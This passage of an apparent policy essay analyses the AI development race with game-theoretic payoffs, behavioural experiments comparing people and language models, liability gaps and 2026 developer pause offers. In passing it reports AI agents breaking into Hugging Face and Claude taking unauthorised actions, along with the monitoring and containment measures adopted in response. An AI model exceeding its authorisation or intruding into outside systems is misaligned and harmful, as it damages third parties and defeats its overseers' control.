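| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models and Claude Opus 5 responded to the stated risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 took unsafe steps on almost every turn when the risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano was cautious even at 10%, where caution lowered its score. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafely 56% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and Claude Sonnet 5 22%.

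Players that raced about equally often could still behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano raced about as often as people, but the rival's previous move only weakly predicted the model's next one. For people, the rival's previous move was by far the best predictor, as it was for Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was its position in the race.

Each model also behaved more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, but every game by Claude Opus 5 followed one of two. A government that tested a policy on thousands of copies of one model could therefore miss many of the ways people would respond.

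Pham and colleagues gave some models a short description of the company executive's appetite for risk, set on a six-point scale. The boldest description raised the share of unsafe steps by 51 to 98 percentage points over the most cautious one, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relationship with play, but the two results aren't really comparable, since the description given to the models was an instruction rather than a measurement.

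Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but got expected payoffs right only 17% of the time. Replacing the names of the two moves with arbitrary letters could also change how it played. A cautious move alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has weighed the danger. A stronger model might do much better, though, so these results don't show that Claude Opus 5 misunderstood the race.

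### When the disaster hits everyone

In both of those experiments, a setback caused by one player's recklessness couldn't hurt the rival. Older experiments on climate change do include a shared loss. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original version. Six people received €40 each and had ten rounds to put €120 into a common fund. If they failed, they faced a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept.

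A player who paid a fair share of €20 was certain to keep €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid, each player could expect to keep €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Paying was clearly better for everyone at 90%. That severe risk encouraged cooperation, but only about half the groups reached the target.

Players do much better when they can make proposals and know exactly where the danger starts. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy poker chips for the group, and everyone lost €15 if the group bought too few. Eighteen of 20 groups avoided the loss when they knew they needed 150 chips, but none of the other 20 did when the required number could be anything from 100 to 200.

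Groups that knew the threshold cooperated just as well when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 as when they knew its size. Disagreement over whether an AI catastrophe would kill a million people or a billion may therefore harm cooperation less than disagreement over which system would cause it.

The number of chips each player would buy depended on how much difference one more chip could make. After the cheap chips ran out, each additional one cost a player €1 and returned 5 cents, a net cost of 95 cents. If the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, one more chip reduced the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*. When everyone else was contributing enough to be safe, it was worth doing the same if

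15/*R* > 0.95

or if *R* was less than about 15.8. Above that, the coordination game became a prisoner's dilemma.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students. With a range of 10 chips, four of ten groups guaranteed that they would avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 20, all ten groups suffered the loss.

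In this model, players can tolerate more uncertainty about where the danger begins if the catastrophe is larger. If the loss were €100 instead of €15, they could sustain cooperation with an uncertainty range of up to 105 chips. So if the loss from an AI catastrophe grew faster than what rivals give up by holding back, they could keep cooperating under greater uncertainty. The experiments didn't test such a large loss, and in a race, holding back would include giving up a growing prize.

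Better warnings can help, but they may need to be very precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a game in groups of six for ten rounds. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90% of groups contributed enough to reach it. When they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, 30% of groups contributed $120.

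Halfway through the game, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range. When the new range was $84 to $156, 40% of groups reached $120, compared with 70% when it was $108 to $132. With only ten groups in each condition, even the improvement from 30% to 70% wasn't statistically significant. Only 20% of the groups with the narrower range contributed the $132 needed to be certain of avoiding the loss.

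An AI accident would probably be a much vaguer warning. It might show that systems are becoming dangerous, but not whether the next model or one five years away would cause a catastrophe.

Talking helped more when players had good reason to keep their word. In the 2012 experiment, 98% of players who knew the threshold contributed at least as much as they had pledged, but most of those who didn't know it contributed less than they had pledged. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication improved results, although it had no effect on committed free riders. Players in the AI race experiment couldn't make pledges, so they had to judge rivals by their moves.

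### From students to ministers

The race games offer a prize for beating a rival and the climate games include a shared disaster, but none of these experiments combines the two. They therefore can't show how people would respond if both stakes grew, or which would influence them more.

The sums were also tiny, and someone who would gamble with a £2 prize might be far more careful with a country. Ministers and executives have advisers, more time and people who will hold them responsible for a disaster. But they may lose their jobs for falling behind, and some reached those jobs by being unusually competitive. It isn't clear whether they would be more or less cautious than the players.

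The race experiment also removed two of the three differences between the stakes. Players saw their risk as an exact percentage, and both the prize and the setback came at the end of a short game. Even then, people barely responded to the difference between a 60% and a 90% risk. A minister has to choose between expert risk estimates that differ a thousandfold, for a disaster that may come years later. That seems likely to make the danger even easier to neglect, though good advisers could counteract it.

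Policy exercises are closer to the decisions governments would face. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants recommended a course of action to the US president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed what it considered the threshold for AGI and asked for government support.

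Participants who gave less weight to the threat to humanity than to the threat of falling behind wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage also favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

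The participants were responding to the same scenario, so their disagreement came from how they judged the stakes. But the exercise can't show whether each participant who chose to race did so because they thought the danger was small, or played down the danger because they already wanted to race.

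## Where developers' and governments' payoffs differ, and what their offers to slow down show

The participants in the RAND exercise all advised the same president, but in the real race, companies make the first decisions about speed. A company and its government could agree on the probability of every outcome and still disagree about slowing down, because they stand to gain and lose different things.

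### The most a company can lose

A company in the AI race hopes for revenue and a higher market value. If it causes a disaster, it can lose at most everything it owns. Under limited liability, its shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares.

Suppose a firm is worth $1 trillion, and speeding up adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. Society's expected loss is $5 trillion, while the firm's is 5% of $1 trillion, or $50 billion. If speeding up would raise the firm's value to $1.2 trillion if no disaster occurred, its expected value would be 95% of that, or $1.14 trillion. Its shareholders would be $140 billion better off on average, but everyone else would need to gain almost $5 trillion for the risk to be worthwhile for society.

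The next table keeps the firm's value and the added risk the same and changes the size of the disaster.

| Damage | Expected loss to society | Expected loss to the firm | Firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | $50 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $500 billion | $50 billion | 10% |
| $100 trillion | $5 trillion | $50 billion | 1% |

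The firm's share may be even smaller, because the table assumes that it pays for all the damage it can afford. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. A firm that expected a court to assign it only half the blame would expect to lose less, unless the disaster ruined its business anyway. Amodei adds that liability is not enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees because the incentives don't align, though in the table they do until the damage reaches $1 trillion. Tan's proposal for collateral has the same limit.

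The cap also affects which stakes grow faster. If the damage AI could do rises from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, society's *c* grows a hundredfold but the firm's stays the same. The firm's *c* grows only if a disaster becomes more likely or the firm becomes more valuable, and a more valuable firm usually has a bigger prize to race for. A growing catastrophe loss could therefore turn the race into a coordination game for governments while companies remain in a prisoner's dilemma.

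Higher valuations close little of this gap. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to The Irish Times (2026). By late September, its leaked prospectus for a share offering set out a path to more than $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If the firm in the example doubled in value, its expected loss would be $100 billion, still only 2% of society's.

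### Disasters that owners survive

Limited liability protects owners' money, but it wouldn't save founders from extinction, and they have less to gain from extra wealth than almost anyone else. Under Jones's utility function with a coefficient of 2, the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for unlimited wealth falls from 14% for an average American to about 0.014% for someone who already consumes a thousand times as much. Money is therefore a poor explanation for why a billionaire would knowingly run a 5% risk of extinction. Better explanations are power, fame, a longer life, and the belief that someone else will build the technology anyway.

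The gap between private and public interests is widest when a disaster does far more damage than the company could pay for but leaves its owners alive. Amodei estimates that AI agents taking over the internet could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A trillion-dollar company could in principle pay for that, but not for an engineered epidemic that killed tens of millions of people, which its owners would probably survive.

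Investors with diversified portfolios should want an AI firm to be more careful than its founders want it to be, because a disaster would also hurt their other holdings. But these investors also have a lot to lose from a slowdown. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to hopes for AI, and about a third of American wealth is in those same shares.

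### Why a state might race harder than its companies

A state gains tax revenue and power from AI, and it bears its whole population's losses. If a quarter of the $100 trillion in damage fell on its own people, its expected loss would be $1.25 trillion, or 25 times the firm's. It also has little reason to care which of its own companies wins. In a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, the first-mover gain *g* is large for each company but close to zero for the US government, which could slow both at once. The country would then get AI's benefits later and have a smaller lead over foreign rivals.

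The smaller lead may matter more to a government than all the other considerations. A company can lose at most its trillion dollars, whether from a disaster or from falling behind, but a state that falls behind could lose its independence. Suppose a government considers foreign domination as bad as losing $40 trillion, and holding back makes it five percentage points more likely. Restraint then has an expected cost of $2 trillion, more than the $1.25 trillion the government would save by avoiding the added risk of disaster. The government would race, and might push companies that wanted to slow down to race too. If holding back added only three points, the expected cost would be $1.2 trillion and restraint would be barely worthwhile.

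Treasury Secretary Bessent made a similar argument in September, Axios reported: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China will race whatever the United States does, American restraint prevents only the additional danger of having a second country in the race. But Bessent's statement includes no evidence that China will do so, and Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States.

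### What an offer to slow down can reveal

An actor in either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game has good reason to say, "I'll slow down if you do." In the RAND payoffs with *c* at 10, each country gets 60 if both hold back, 50 if both race, and 66 if it races alone, so it wants an agreement but would gain by breaking it. With *c* at 25, the figures are 60, 35 and 51, so it wants an agreement and would keep it if its rival did. A country in either position can truthfully say it prefers mutual restraint to a race. The offer rules out only an actor that prefers the race, perhaps because it is confident of winning.

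A country can reveal more by doing something that lowers its own payoff. Suppose such an act would persuade its rival to hold back, and that both countries would race without it. A country that planned to cheat would get 66 instead of 50, so it would give up at most 16 to be trusted. A country that planned to keep its word would get 60 instead of 35, so it would give up as much as 25. If the act lowers a country's payoff by 20, only the second country will do it. In general, a cheat will give up as much as *g* for its rival's trust, and a sincere partner will give up as much as *c*. This follows from the RAND payoffs, though it isn't a result in the study. As *c* grows relative to *g*, sincere countries can more easily prove that they are sincere.

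An offer to slow down shows little unless it involves a real sacrifice. A company that pauses when it has to repair its systems anyway gives up very little, and it could even make money from a safety promise that attracts customers or investors.

Agreeing to mutual inspections is weaker evidence of good faith than it seems, because even the country that would like to cheat should accept them. It gets 60 from a deal that neither side can break and 50 from a race. Its agreement therefore doesn't show whether it would keep its word without inspections, though having inspections makes that question less important. Opposing inspections on equal terms is stronger evidence of a country's intentions, because a country that plans to comply has little to hide except trade or military secrets.

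How to interpret an offer to slow down also depends on who is ahead. A leader can propose a freeze to protect its lead, and a laggard can propose one to catch up. Either proposal can still be sincere, but rivals will look for these motives.

### What developers offered in 2026

The table lists the main offers from developers and what each depended on.

| Month | Offer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis thinks he would support a pause | All competitors pause too |
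| June | Anthropic expects to slow down or pause | Other leading developers verifiably do the same |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse a request for tools to pace development | Neither promises to slow down |
| September | Anthropic will give outside evaluators access like an employee's | None |
| November | OpenAI's chief scientist proposes common limits on development | Laboratories each adopt them |

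Before the June offer, Anthropic had withdrawn a stronger promise. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to stop development if its models outpaced its ability to guarantee safety, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a roadmap that let it decide for itself whether to stop, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

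The change is consistent with either game, because racing is the best response to a racing rival in both. It does show that competition makes a promise to stop unilaterally hard to keep, even for a company that became known for such promises.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, contains the most detailed conditional offer. The company wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and all of them could verify one another's restraint. This is a forecast of its own behaviour, and the company faces no penalty if the forecast is wrong. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

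Anthropic's essay called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continued while others paused could inherit the lead. Training runs are also much easier to hide than missile silos. This sounds like a prisoner's dilemma, although the essay doesn't compare the gain from defecting with the harm the defector would suffer. Anthropic said one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would achieve much less and mainly change who was in front.

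In the July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", 1,224 signatories from the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. This was less than many of the statement's supporters wanted. The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down at that point (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In its endorsement, OpenAI said only that the world might someday need to pace AI.

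The Decoder observed that the signatories disagreed with one another. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes one OpenAI employee who thought survival depended on a coordinated slowdown and another who opposed stopping. By one count soon after publication, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so these figures are weak evidence of what most employees thought.

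Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, considered the statement too soft. He compared experts' disagreement over the chance of disaster to engineers arguing over whether a bridge was 2–20% or over 90% likely to collapse. Officials would close such a bridge at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the danger called for stronger words but thought fewer people would have signed a stronger statement.

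### Pauses, evaluators and loss curves

Both companies did stop some training that summer without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI paused for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, Nolan reported. Anthropic had previously argued that there was no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It said the pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the enclosures where it tests its models.

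OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

These pauses were a bigger sacrifice than words alone, and competitors could have gained ground during them. But they were short, covered only part of each company's work, and fixed a problem that exposed both companies to lawsuits and lost customers. They are good evidence that developers respond to dangers when they would have to pay for the damage themselves, but much weaker evidence that a company would give up its lead to prevent a disaster it couldn't pay for. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable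 pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

Any slowdown in development was brief. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Within days its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. At that rate, a company that shut down completely for four weeks would still make about 1.85 times the previous year's progress.

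This doesn't break Anthropic's June promise, whose conditions nobody had met. It also doesn't contradict Amodei's September plan, which explicitly allows training and technical progress to continue. The plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, which is to give outside evaluators ongoing access. The second is for companies in democracies to coordinate with each other, and the third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

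Admitting evaluators was Anthropic's most informative step, because it didn't wait for its rivals to do the same and because a company that planned to cheat would have more to lose from it than an honest one. The results so far show how difficult verification will be. METR could freely report its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

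That is a reasonable concern, and METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But a rival checking Anthropic's restraint must trust METR's reading of evidence the rival can't see. METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it, so even full access may not be enough to tell how fast a laboratory is moving.

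A common measure could help laboratories agree on when to slow down. In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Researchers often express this loss as perplexity, where a value of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree not to pass certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough.

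Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A lab could therefore stay within a loss limit while its systems became much more capable.

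Both companies voluntarily published a loss curve, a small sacrifice that gives rivals some information they could use. The curves make a later promise easier to define, but neither company has said it will stop at a particular loss, and the curves are self-reported.

### How much is marketing

Anthropic filed confidentially for its share offering on Monday of the same week it called for a way to pause. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent industry critic, argued that the company wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take, according to Outlook Business. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, objected that Anthropic warned of catastrophe and then raced ahead anyway: "you want the government to save us from... you". Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) connects the episode to an older accusation that Anthropic engages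 in "doom marketing" by advertising its products as dangerously good.

The timing is suggestive but could support either side. Warnings that AI may soon build itself make a company's technology sound valuable. But a real pause would delay its revenue, so a company that thought a pause likely would have reason to avoid the subject just before selling shares. Marcus's explanation is most plausible if Anthropic considered a pause very unlikely. Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus, but this is weak evidence of what it believes, because companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every risk.

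Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the question of Anthropic's motive, since the company was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed to slow it. Karpf also questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal, though their companies weren't in front. That counts a little against the idea that pacing simply protects Anthropic's lead, but a competitor gives up almost nothing by praising a plan that hasn't taken effect.

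Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a commercial explanation for why companies adopt safety practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice. If this is right, some precautions benefit a company commercially and will survive competition, but adopting them is weak evidence that the company would make sacrifices for safety. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue and substantial parts of its lead at many points, and those decisions would be better evidence.

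OpenAI's record is just as mixed. In September, Altman said the company would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. But OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it may have given up little by delaying. A New York Times report from the same day, which Basu also describes, found that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before that summer's attacks.

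Lobbying reveals more about a developer's intentions than share offerings do. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, as Axios reported. A company that intends to honour a pacing agreement should want its competitors to face compulsory audits. OpenAI may have had good objections to particular bills, but its lobbying fits badly with its support for verification.

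Anthropic's own chief, Amodei, also gives the strongest reason to doubt the company's June offer. In January, he agreed that a mutual pause would be better for the world. By November, he was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, would lose much of its force if those states verifiably paused too. His other reasons, the great benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would apply even to a perfectly verified pause, so a rival would have grounds to doubt that Anthropic would join one. The company still supports slowing down and plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

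Commercial motives explain much of what these companies did, but probably not all of it. A company can market itself without letting outsiders watch its research, and marketing would be an odd reason for staff to resign. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left in September, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Giving up such a job is a sacrifice that shows what Coxon believes, but it doesn't show what the company would do.

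### Who should act first

In July, employees of the leading companies asked the US government for help. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all leading laboratories to immediately set up a pacing framework with independent verification, because AI was probably advancing faster than governments could respond. Later that month, the federal government also left safety largely to the companies.

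OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reported that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. The accord mentions possible future laws but, as reported, contains no promise to slow down.

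The accord lets companies decide how fast to go, though they would bear the smallest share of the losses from a very large disaster. A government could justify this if it thought companies knew much more about the danger than officials did. They probably do, but that knowledge doesn't make them liable for the losses.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might also prevent companies from coordinating a pause on their own. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. So the lack of an agreement is weak evidence that companies would break one. The government would give up little by exempting verified safety agreements from antitrust law. An exemption would show whether companies' offers to slow down were serious, because it would remove their best excuse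 for not acting on them.

The government has been willing to slow releases. Nolan reported that by late July, Anthropic had suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. These measures limited who could use powerful systems but didn't stop the companies from building better ones, so they are consistent with a government that wants to protect its lead.

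### Signals between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made a smaller commitment to each other. When Trump hosted Xi Jinping for a state visit in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped system for a deliberate attack. But it wouldn't require either country to slow down, and both would want it even in a prisoner's dilemma, so agreeing to one doesn't show whether either would keep a promise of restraint.

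American offers to slow down may also look self-interested from China. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as an attempt to freeze the American lead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), written in Shanghai two weeks after Anthropic's June essay, noted how soon the call came after the company's share filing. If Chinese readers dismiss American warnings as marketing, the warnings can't make them more willing to hold back.

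Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes a signal that would require a much bigger sacrifice. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

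Epoch AI estimates that American models have led Chinese ones by seven months on average. A three-month pause would use up almost half of that lead if Chinese developers kept going. Accepting that loss could distinguish a sincere partner from a cheat, and the loss would be limited because the United States could resume development. But the pause would work as a signal only if China believed it was real. American laboratories that kept training in secret would lose almost none of their lead, so they would have to admit inspectors whom Beijing trusted, and they already hesitate to show their evidence to one another.

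Lifland and colleagues think that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Amodei is more optimistic about what an extra year or two could achieve. But even one year is longer than the seven-month lead, so the United States would fall behind if it slowed down that much, unless China also held back or the lead grew. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to restrain China's progress. Tighter restrictions could give American developers some of that time, but they might also make China less willing to slow down too.
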